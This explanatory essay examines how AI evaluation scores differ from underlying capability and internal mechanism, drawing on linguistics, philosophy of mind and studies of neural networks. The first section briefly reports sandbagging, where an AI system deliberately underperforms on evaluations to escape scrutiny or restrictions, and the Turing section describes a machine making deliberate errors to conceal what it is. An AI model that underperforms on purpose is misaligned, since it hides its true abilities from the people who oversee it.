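# Task performance and internal capability in the evaluation of AI systems

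## What a test score records and what lies behind it

Evaluating an AI system means setting it tasks, scoring the results, and drawing conclusions from the scores about what the system can do. Developers, regulators and buyers all rely on such evaluations. A score of 80 out of 100 on a chemistry test records that on a certain day, with certain instructions and a certain amount of computing time, the system gave 80 answers that matched the answer key. The score is a record of that event and not a property of the system, in the way that weight is a property of a person.

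*Task performance* is what a system accomplishes on given tasks under stated conditions. *Capability* is what the system could accomplish under suitable conditions, whether or not a particular test brings it out. An *internal enabler* is a property inside the system that makes the performance possible, such as how fast it computes, how much it can hold in memory, or how well its internal activity represents the subject. If fixing a confusing instruction raises the chemistry system's score from 80 to 92, its performance has improved, but its capability and everything inside it have stayed the same.

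Capability is the hardest of these to pin down because it concerns what a system would do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is not obvious what trying means for a program. In practice, evaluators vary the prompt, add tools or train the model a little further to see how high the score goes, which is usually called *elicitation*. When a system fails, it is always possible that better elicitation would have produced a success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, also lists "sandbagging", in which a system performs below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

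An engineer can measure an enabler such as processing speed without setting any chemistry questions. Explaining how enablers combine to produce a result is harder, and psychologists have studied this problem in humans for a century. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews their attempts. Some abilities, such as vocabulary, rely on stored knowledge, and others, such as solving an unfamiliar problem, rely on processing power. Researchers have proposed both processing speed and working memory to explain test scores. Working memory correlates highly with reasoning ability, but the literature also includes an argument that limits on working memory help people learn in complex domains, so more of an enabler need not mean better performance.

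### Competence and performance

The distinction has an older form in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that language in actual situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and errors affect it but are not part of the grammar, so a linguist has to infer a speaker's knowledge of the language from it.

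Some grammatical English sentences are too hard for most readers to follow. One of Chomsky's examples contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". A reader has to keep the man in mind while starting on the boy, then keep both in mind while reading about the students, before finishing the clauses one by one. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" has just as many relative clauses but is easy to follow, because the reader never has to go back to an unfinished one. The same grammar covers both sentences, but the nested one requires holding more in memory than most readers can.

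A clause nested inside another clause of the same type seems to be harder to understand than other kinds of nesting, and a small memory alone would not produce that difference. Chomsky tentatively suggested that the mind has one procedure for each kind of phrase and has difficulty starting a procedure that is already running. The pattern of failures gives a clue to how the mind is organised that a count of failures could not.

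The 1965 distinction between competence and performance does not exactly match the terms used in AI evaluation. Competence then meant knowledge of grammar, and memory limits were among the things that interfered with its use. Someone assessing a machine groups memory and speed with knowledge, because all three help make a result possible. Cognitive scientists also now apply the term "competence" well beyond grammar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives a common definition as the internal knowledge underlying a particular capacity.

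Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, using examples from infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control may have hidden what they knew. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky learned sign language, which doesn't require a human vocal tract, but he still never acquired the syntax, making it more credible that he lacked the underlying knowledge. Firestone also describes the opposite problem, in which a human and a machine perform alike for different underlying reasons.

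*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that cannot answer in the format that a false-belief test requires. Such a test checks whether the test-taker understands that other people can believe untrue things. The model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

### Marr's three levels

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance does little to separate the different things inside a system. In 1982, the vision neuroscientist David Marr offered a finer scheme. He argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which a supermarket cash register can illustrate.

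The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers the procedure. A register might use decimal numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying whenever a column passes 9. The level of hardware covers the physical parts, which can vary even when the procedure stays the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a circuit.

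Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. How much work an operation takes therefore depends on how the number is represented, which is why the quality of representations counts as an enabler.

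A test score bears most directly on the top level, since it records whether a system gave the right outputs for a sample of inputs. Two cash registers that print identical bills may differ at every lower level. Marr also observed that algorithms can be told apart by how they fail, since different ones tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio applied this to their own work on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Evidence from human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the algorithm they had published in 1976, and the same kind of evidence favoured their 1979 algorithm, which had the same underlying computational theory.

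### The parts of a language model

Much current evaluation concerns large language models, which are networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Text enters as *tokens*, chunks that may be words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. It attributes a well-known failure of earlier models, miscounting the r's in "strawberry", to their receiving the word in chunks instead of letters.

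Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses the model's *parameters*, the values that training adjusts, to revise the numbers based on the surrounding tokens. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which stay fixed when the model is in use, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains. One run of the input through all the layers, called a *forward pass*, yields the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs another pass.

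A *representation*, in a network, is the pattern of activity that stands for an input or a concept. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" enters the network as the same numbers whether the sentence concerns a river or a deposit, but has very different numbers by the end. A *linear probe* tests what information such a pattern contains. A researcher runs many sentences of both kinds through the model, records the activity *h* at some layer, and trains a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and outputs "river" when the total is above zero. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the activity held the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

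A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters. Any other information it uses has to fit in the *context window*, the text the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and its own output so far. Windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as a million, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes this hard limit from an effective window, often much smaller, beyond which reasoning gets worse.

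*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Each token requires another forward pass, so a model that writes out its reasoning uses more computation per question, but it also takes longer and fills more of its context window.

The *model* is the trained network. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. A chatbot, for example, may combine a model with content filters and a user interface. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tools, manages its steps and passes on its answers. It can raise a score by supplying a calculator, but its tool descriptions also take up space in the context. A score is primarily a result of the whole system, and anyone who reports it as a fact about the model assumes that another harness would have given much the same result.

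### Two invented systems with the same score

In a hypothetical example, systems P and Q both score 80 on a test of 100 chemistry questions, each with four possible answers.

Of the test questions, 73 appeared in P's training data, and P stored the answers. This could easily happen, since developers train models on much of the web, which includes many published tests. P guesses at the other 27 and gets about seven right. Q has stored no answers and works through each question in twenty steps of written reasoning. Each step is correct 98.9% of the time, and any error makes the answer wrong. The chance that all twenty steps are correct is 0.989²⁰, or about 0.80.

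| Condition (invented figures) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80 | 80 |
| Every question reworded | 49 | 80 |
| Original wording, half the time | 80 | 25 |
| Original wording, inside a very long document | 70 | 54 |

When an examiner rewords the questions without changing their meaning, P recognises only 32 of them. It guesses on the other 68 and gets 17 right. Q's steps do not depend on the exact wording, so its score stays the same.

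Half the time makes no difference to P, which needs very few forward passes to recall an answer. Q has finished ten steps out of twenty when the time runs out, has to guess, and lands at chance. (Real questions vary in length, so a real system would decline more gradually.)

In the last condition, each question sits somewhere in several hundred pages of irrelevant text. P now recognises 60 questions and guesses ten more. Q has to keep track of its working in a crowded context window, and its reliability per step falls from 98.9% to 97%. This lowers its chance of getting all 20 steps right from about 80% to about 54%.

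Even repeating the original test would hint at the difference. P gets the same 73 questions right every time and guesses the rest, so its total has a standard deviation of just over two points. Q gets different questions wrong on each run, and the standard deviation of its total is four points.

Which system is more capable depends on the conditions of use. For a help desk that receives the same hundred questions in the same words, P is as accurate as Q and costs far less to run, but a laboratory with new questions needs Q. Philosophers dispute whether stored answers amount to an ability at all. Real models probably recall some answers and work out others, and a single total score counts both together.

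### What goes into a score

A score depends jointly on the enablers, the demands of the task, the elicitation and chance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators infer capability from a score and do not measure it directly. They write the score on question *i* as a sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score and θᵢ the capability on that question. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift from the question's phrasing, r(h) the shift from settings such as the randomness of token selection, and g(c) the shift from context such as the system's standing instructions. The last term, εᵢ, is chance. Averaging over many runs shrinks the chance term but not the other shifts, because they change the score in the same direction each time. A benchmark usually has only one phrasing per question, so the effect of phrasing remains in the averaged score.

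Jo and Wilson treat capability as average performance across the natural phrasings of a question. On that definition, if the rewordings are typical, P's capability is about 49, Q's is about 80, and the published wording adds 31 points to P's score.

The sum is useful for bookkeeping, but its terms differ from system to system. Halving the time lowered Q's score by 55 points and left P's unchanged, so an evaluator cannot apply the same time-limit correction to both. This makes scores harder to compare, but it helps evaluators learn about a system's internal capability, because a change of conditions strains some enablers and not others. Statistical models of ability instead work from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

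Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to report settings, tools, context window, computing budget and variation between repeated runs. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell P from Q. Pooling many benchmarks would not necessarily help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a capability score for each model from its results on existing tests, without considering speed or price. A system that needs a few forward passes per answer and one that needs thousands would receive the same capability score if their benchmark scores matched.

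## Arguments about what behaviour can prove

Rewording the questions revealed a difference between the two invented chemistry systems, but philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether enough testing would always show how a system gets its answers. They were originally asking whether a machine could think, but the same arguments apply to what a benchmark score can establish.

### Turing's game

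In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

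Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason, so losing would not prove that it could not think. He said this need not trouble anyone if some machine could play well. He also saw that a machine might have to perform worse than it could, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A machine programmed for the game would therefore make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, a player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

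One worry is that a machine might pass a test by reciting. Turing responded by pointing to the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet. The examiner asks why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical one. A recording of a sonnet could not answer these questions.

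### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the oral examination by reciting stored replies. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large team of programmers lists all those in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types.

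Block judged that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, and that no amount of good behaviour, actual or potential, is enough by itself.

The argument has force because the table machine passes even a version of the test that Block had improved to help its defenders. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, about two hundred lines long, only picked out keywords and returned stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed that somebody could define a sensible reply. He also replaced the tendency to reply sensibly with the *capacity* to do so, which covers a system that could answer well but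 has some reason not to.

Block used a chess example to answer the complaint that he was just redefining "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves into the other game. Anyone who learns this stops crediting Jones with the chess, but nobody would say that the meaning of "good at chess" had changed, because ordinary usage already allows that impressive behaviour can be misleading.

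Block claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as looking everything up, are too simple to count as intelligent. He did not require machines to work like people. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but turned out to have quite different psychological mechanisms.

### How big the table would be

In practice nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges totalling 100 words. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is roughly the number of possible exchanges totalling only 20 words.

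That count is too high for Block's machine, because most strings of words are gibberish and a well-designed table would not store them all. Block also described a smaller version, a branching tree with one stored reply to each thing the interrogator might type, so the number of entries grows only with the interrogator's words. He suggested restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. The table below shows the count after these reductions, assuming that the interrogator types half the words.

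| Version of the table | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every 100-word exchange, 10,000-word vocabulary | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| The same, as a tree | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Tree, Basic English only | about 10¹⁴⁶ |
| Every 100-word exchange, ten sensible choices for each word | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Tree, ten sensible choices for each word | 10⁵⁰ |
| The same tree for a 2,000-word conversation | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

With every space-saving measure applied, a table for 100 words needs only 10⁵⁰ entries, so the number of atoms available does not quite rule out a table for a very short chat, though it does rule out one for a long chat. Block put an hour-long test at about 100 sentences of 20 words and roughly estimated the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

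The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended Turing's test against the objection that a machine could pass it by looking up memorised replies in a table. Such a machine would have to reply in time, and no signal travels faster than light, so it could not use the distant parts of an enormous table. Shieber calculated from the physical limits on storing and sending information that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. He summarised the result in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

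If that is right, a long and successful conversation is evidence about the inside of a machine, because it shows that the machine is not just reciting. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible, so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. A monkey at a typewriter might also pass by luck. But he proposes a standard of statistical proof under weak physical assumptions, which people accept almost everywhere else.

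Block had anticipated the objection about size and gave two answers. The first was that Turing's defenders were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be possible to refute it. He imagined a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes fit inside a head. This answer succeeds against a definition of intelligence, but it gives an evaluator no reason to suspect that a real system works like the counterexample.

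Block's second answer is more useful. People in a long test misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine might match them by combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Shieber's calculation covers only memorising machines, so it can't be used to estimate how much cleverness such a hybrid would need. Shieber says that he has defeated only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed.

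The argument that a lookup table would be too large to exist physically also depends on the interrogator being able to ask anything. A published test of 100 questions needs a table with only 100 entries, and 73 were enough for the first chemistry system. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters cannot contain a table of all hour-long conversations, but it can easily contain the answers to every benchmark on the web.

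In Shieber's comparison, critics of Turing's test treat intelligence like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so someone can have the symptoms without the germ. Defenders treat it like fluency in Italian. Someone who has just spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it, because speaking that way *is* fluency. Much of what evaluators want to know about AI systems, such as whether a system can write working code, resembles fluency. An internal enabler resembles the germ. Working code is good evidence that something inside the system produces it, but several different things could.

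### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The definition of a capability that Carro and colleagues report, reliable success if the system "tried", comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who adapted it from work on human abilities. If a person is sitting on the beach, her staying dry is no evidence that she can't swim. The condition about trying sets such cases aside. Harding and Sharadin apply it to language models without assuming that the models are agents.

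On their account, an evaluator testing a claim of ability has to specify a set of *queries*, which are occasions for showing the ability, and a condition for success on each. To test whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, for example, the evaluator might show him a mixture of vases and compare his judgements with what experts know. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, the results are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. This is the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Validity also depends on where the system will be used, so a model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies needs a test with plenty of those.

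A query differs from a prompt. For the ability to add two-digit numbers, the query is a pair of numbers, which the evaluator may turn into many different prompts. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They count everything else, including the procedure for choosing a token from those scores, as background conditions. They regard this boundary as a convention. If some software stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model.

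If an evaluator changes a system too much while testing it, the result describes a different system. Block noted a similar difficulty in a footnote. If "can" meant only "possibly does", everyone would have far too many abilities, since some possible surgery or training would enable almost anyone to do almost anything. He distinguished the capacities someone has from those they might have had. The same problem arises in elicitation. A better prompt plausibly brings out what a model can already do, while extensive further training may teach it something new, but there is no sharp line between the two.

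In the addition example, there are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 pairs. A table of all 8,100 sums would succeed every time, so on a purely behavioural account, where success means giving the right total, the table has the ability to add two-digit numbers. Block would object, and Harding and Sharadin leave room for the objection because they allow the condition for success to cover internal states as well as outputs. An evaluator could require a system to represent certain properties of the numbers or carry out a certain kind of computation. Whether stored answers count then becomes a choice that the evaluator should state in advance.

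### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone is concerned with comparisons that hold humans and machines to different standards. He calls for "species-fair" comparisons and discusses three ways to make them, mostly with image classifiers in mind: putting human limitations on the machine, putting the machine's limitations on the human, or giving each a version of the task suited to it.

Researchers have produced images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence as familiar objects. Part of this apparent difference in vision came from a difference in the permitted answers. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "meaningless pattern" is not on the list. When experimenters gave people the same kind of restricted choice and asked them to guess the machine's label, they did much better than chance.

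Researchers still disagree about how to compare humans and models fairly. Some want both to take exactly the same test, which makes the conditions easier to check. Others want each to take a test designed around how it works, since identical instructions can place quite different demands on a person and a language model. Adapted tests get closer to the underlying ability, but they give the experimenter more freedom to help one side.

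Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two opposite errors. The first is to take a failure as proof of inability while overlooking an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Experiments that remove such demands have raised some models' scores. The second, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a success because the mechanism behind it is not the human one.

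Block's Martians show that his objection to the table is not mechanistic chauvinism. A pocket calculator is very good at adding, even though it uses binary, which few people do. The table of 8,100 sums is a poor adder because it has no answer for 100 plus 7, not because it works differently from people. An unfamiliar mechanism should therefore count against a success only when there is reason to think the mechanism will fail on cases the ability is supposed to cover.

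### Should evaluators care how it works?

Two papers from spring 2026 take nearly opposite positions on what behaviour can prove. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that AI research inherited a rule from Turing about what counts as evidence, and that this rule cannot support claims that a system reasons or understands. When a language model passes a medical licensing exam, the result establishes that the model produced correct answers by some unknown means, but people report it as evidence of medical reasoning, which is a claim about process. Konigsberg thinks harder or cleaner benchmarks will not close this gap.

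Turing replied to this sort of complaint that we never observe other people's thoughts either, yet we politely assume that they have them. Konigsberg answers that we know a great deal about other people besides what they say. When someone reports being in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system, learned the word by being hurt, and shares our evolutionary history. Each of these facts independently supports the inference from her words to her inner state. We lack this evidence for a machine, so the same words prove less.

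Konigsberg compares AI evaluation to psychology, where for much of the period from 1913 to the late 1950s only observable behaviour was accepted as evidence. After that period, psychologists kept running behavioural experiments but began using them to test theories about internal processes. Konigsberg wants AI evaluators to make the same change.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people. It lists ten cognitive faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample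 of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues intend the framework to measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They do not want to favour any particular design, and they expect that some features of human cognition will not matter for machines. For example, they assess memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time, without using the human division into short-term and long-term stores.

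They also want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose their systems' components, which may also be hard to separate. A result for the model alone would not represent how the product performs in use. They add that having separate parts does not distinguish machines from people, since the human brain also has modules with different but interconnected functions.

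They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system searches the internet during a history test, the test shows that it can search but no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

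The framework is less neutral about mechanism than it sounds. It defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions "by applying logical principles", which describes a process. It also includes the generation of internal thoughts, which it notes may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. It calls for private test questions on the grounds that a system that has already seen the solutions is probably not showing general intelligence, and so excludes one way of getting the right answer. Block similarly argued that anyone who tries to save Turing's test by requiring the machine to avoid an explosion of search has accepted that what happens inside the machine matters.

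Konigsberg underrates what behaviour can reveal. He writes that no behavioural test can tell a system that reasons from one that looks up the same outputs in a table. That is true if the table covers every input, and Shieber's calculation shows that no physical table could do so for open-ended conversation. Konigsberg is also right about networks that provably give the same output on every input while differing internally. But two real systems that agree on a benchmark will often disagree on other inputs.

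The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A board of investigators concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping in response to tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst worked this out entirely from behaviour, because he had a specific rival explanation in mind and arranged conditions in which it predicted different results from real arithmetic ability. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at a 2025 machine-learning conference, and complains that control experiments of this kind are rare in AI.

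The practical disagreement is narrower than the papers suggest. A score on DeepMind's ten faculties is a reasonable summary of what a system does on tasks like those in the test. Calling the score a measure of "reasoning" is a further claim that needs either controls like Pfungst's or evidence from inside the system.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that tests of skill miss intelligence for a different reason. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. The score then reflects that knowledge or data and hides how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account the range of tasks it covers, how hard they are to generalise to, what the system knew at the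 start and how much experience it needed.

Suppose two chess programs reach the same rating, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They have equal skill, but if both started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far better at learning chess. If the first program's designers had built in a century of opening theory, its shorter training would be very little evidence that it learns better.

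Chess also shows why people naturally confuse performance with capability. Nobody is born knowing the game, so we can safely infer that a person who plays well used a general ability to learn it. A program may have come to play well in some other way. Background knowledge about humans supports the inference but does not carry over to machines. Konigsberg finds the same kind of gap in the case of pain.

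Chollet considers task performance a perfectly good measure of success for a system whose only purpose is to handle a task exactly as specified. The measure becomes inadequate when the system has to deal with situations its designers did not plan for.

Chollet's proposed test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small grid puzzles. Each shows a few examples of a grid being transformed, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on basic knowledge that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and that some quantities are larger than others. No entry in a 2024 competition reached the 84 per cent target. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 later scored 87.5 per cent on a related set of puzzles, at an estimated computing cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

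Mitchell's group then gave o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people a simpler set of puzzles, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples without using the intended concept. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, so this is indirect evidence of how it reached its answer. Still, it suggests that even a test designed to limit the advantage of extensive training can give credit for answers reached in unintended ways.

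An evaluator can still observe learning efficiency from outside, by giving the system a new task and seeing how much practice it needs. But Chollet's comparison also requires the system's history, because an evaluator cannot tell from the play of two finished programs how many games each one practised.

### The limits of the examiner

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, examines the evaluator, whereas the arguments above all concern the system under test. He starts from the premise that nobody can grade a difference they cannot detect.

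Let P(*s*) be what an evaluator perceives on receiving an input *s*, which may be a question or a reply. If P(*s*) = P(*t*), then *s* and *t* look identical to the evaluator, so *g*(P(*s*)) = *g*(P(*t*)) for any verdict *g* that depends only on perception. The evaluator's perception therefore partitions all possible inputs into groups, and no such verdict can distinguish two members of the same group.

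A wine examiner who can tell red from white, but not one red from another, will catch a candidate who cannot tell red from white. Such a candidate has to give the same answer for both, so the mistake shows once she has poured one of each. A candidate who can also identify every grape cannot prove it to her, because she cannot tell a correct identification from a wrong one. Passing her test therefore shows that a candidate's palate is at least as fine as hers, but not how much finer it might be. Mahran proves more generally that a behavioural test can establish a lower bound on the distinctions a system draws, but never an upper bound. More effort spent on eliciting answers will not raise the lower bound, but a more discerning examiner can.

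The theory is about telling things apart, which most abilities require but which is enough for only a few of them. In Mahran's central test, a system must return something that the evaluator cannot distinguish from what the evaluator sent, so a device that copies its input passes perfectly without understanding anything. The mathematics also assumes that a system carries no memory from one question to the next. The evaluator can detect a shortfall only by trying both of the inputs that the system confuses, and with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible exchanges of 100 words, most pairs will go untried.

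The same principle explains why the original score could not separate the two chemistry systems. An examiner who compares letters with an answer key receives the same "C" whether the system remembered it or worked it out. Recording how long each answer took or rewording the questions would give her a new distinction. A second examiner with the same answer key would add nothing. Mahran shows that an extra monitor lets an evaluation make finer distinctions only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing monitors separates.

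This also applies to instruments that measure a network's internal activity. If a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, that does not show that the network fails to distinguish them. Konigsberg is right that evidence about internal processes can answer questions that scores leave open, but a researcher who reads a network's activity is also an examiner and has limits too.

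## Networks that give the same answers and differ inside

Konigsberg points out that two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still differ inside, so no examiner could tell them apart by asking questions. Unlike Block's table, which would be too large to fit in the universe, such a pair of networks can fit on a laptop. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the inside of a simple network can vary while its answers stay the same, and when that variation has consequences.

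Most of their results concern two-layer linear networks. The input *x* is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies it by a grid of weights, W₁, to give the hidden representation W₁x. The second layer multiplies that by another grid, W₂, to give the output W₂W₁x. Now take any reversible transformation Q, such as a rotation or a stretch, and replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden representation becomes QW₁x, but the output is

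W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. Every output stays the same, whatever the input, and there are infinitely many choices of Q.

Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with the task of linking items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task as well as possible but made the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, which had nothing to do with the hierarchy.

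Practical networks apply a nonlinear step between layers, so most choices of Q no longer cancel out, but some changes to the weights still leave the output the same. In a common type of network, each neuron passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 doesn't affect the output. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doesn't either. Braun and colleagues trained a network of this type to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network classified every training image the same way as before.

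### What a lopsided representation costs

Two small invented networks illustrate when internal differences matter. Both take in two numbers and return them unchanged. The balanced network multiplies each number by 1 in both layers. The lopsided network multiplies one number by 10 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, and the other by 0.1 and then 10.

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights, W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
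| Second-layer weights, W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Hidden representation of (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Hidden representation of (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Output for any input | same as input | same as input |
| Squared error from weight noise | 8s² | about 400s² |

The last row comes from adding a small random error to each of the eight weights, including the zeros. The errors are independent and have variance s². If E₁ and E₂ are the errors in the two layers, the network now multiplies its input by

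(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂W₁ + E₂E₁

The final term is negligible when s is small. The two middle terms give an expected squared output error, summed over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), of 2s²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in a layer. That sum is 2 for each layer of the balanced network and 100.01 for each layer of the lopsided network. The same amount of noise therefore produces an expected squared error of 8s² in the balanced network and 400.04s² in the lopsided one, about fifty times as much.

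Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this rounding has an even starker effect. If someone rounded every weight to the nearest whole number, the balanced network would still work perfectly, but the lopsided network's two 0.1 weights would become zero, and it would return zero for every input.

Adding noise to the input distinguishes the two networks no better than ordinary inputs do, because the noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for both. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that the linear networks that best withstand input noise include ones with almost arbitrary internal representations. They also concluded that a network can do as well as possible on new data, given what it learned from its training data, with nearly any internal representation.

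Weight noise was the exception. The linear networks that best withstand it all have the same pattern of similarities between their representations, which the training data determine. Experiments on the digit networks were consistent with this. Copies with rescaled, duplicated or useless extra neurons scored the same as the originals until noise was added to the weights, and then most of them got worse faster. Networks with duplicated neurons did better than the other altered networks because the noise in each pair of neurons partly averaged out.

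So a good test score on new questions is useful, but it is not evidence that the network is well organized internally. To find out whether it is, an evaluator has to perturb the network itself.

### Measuring how alike two networks are

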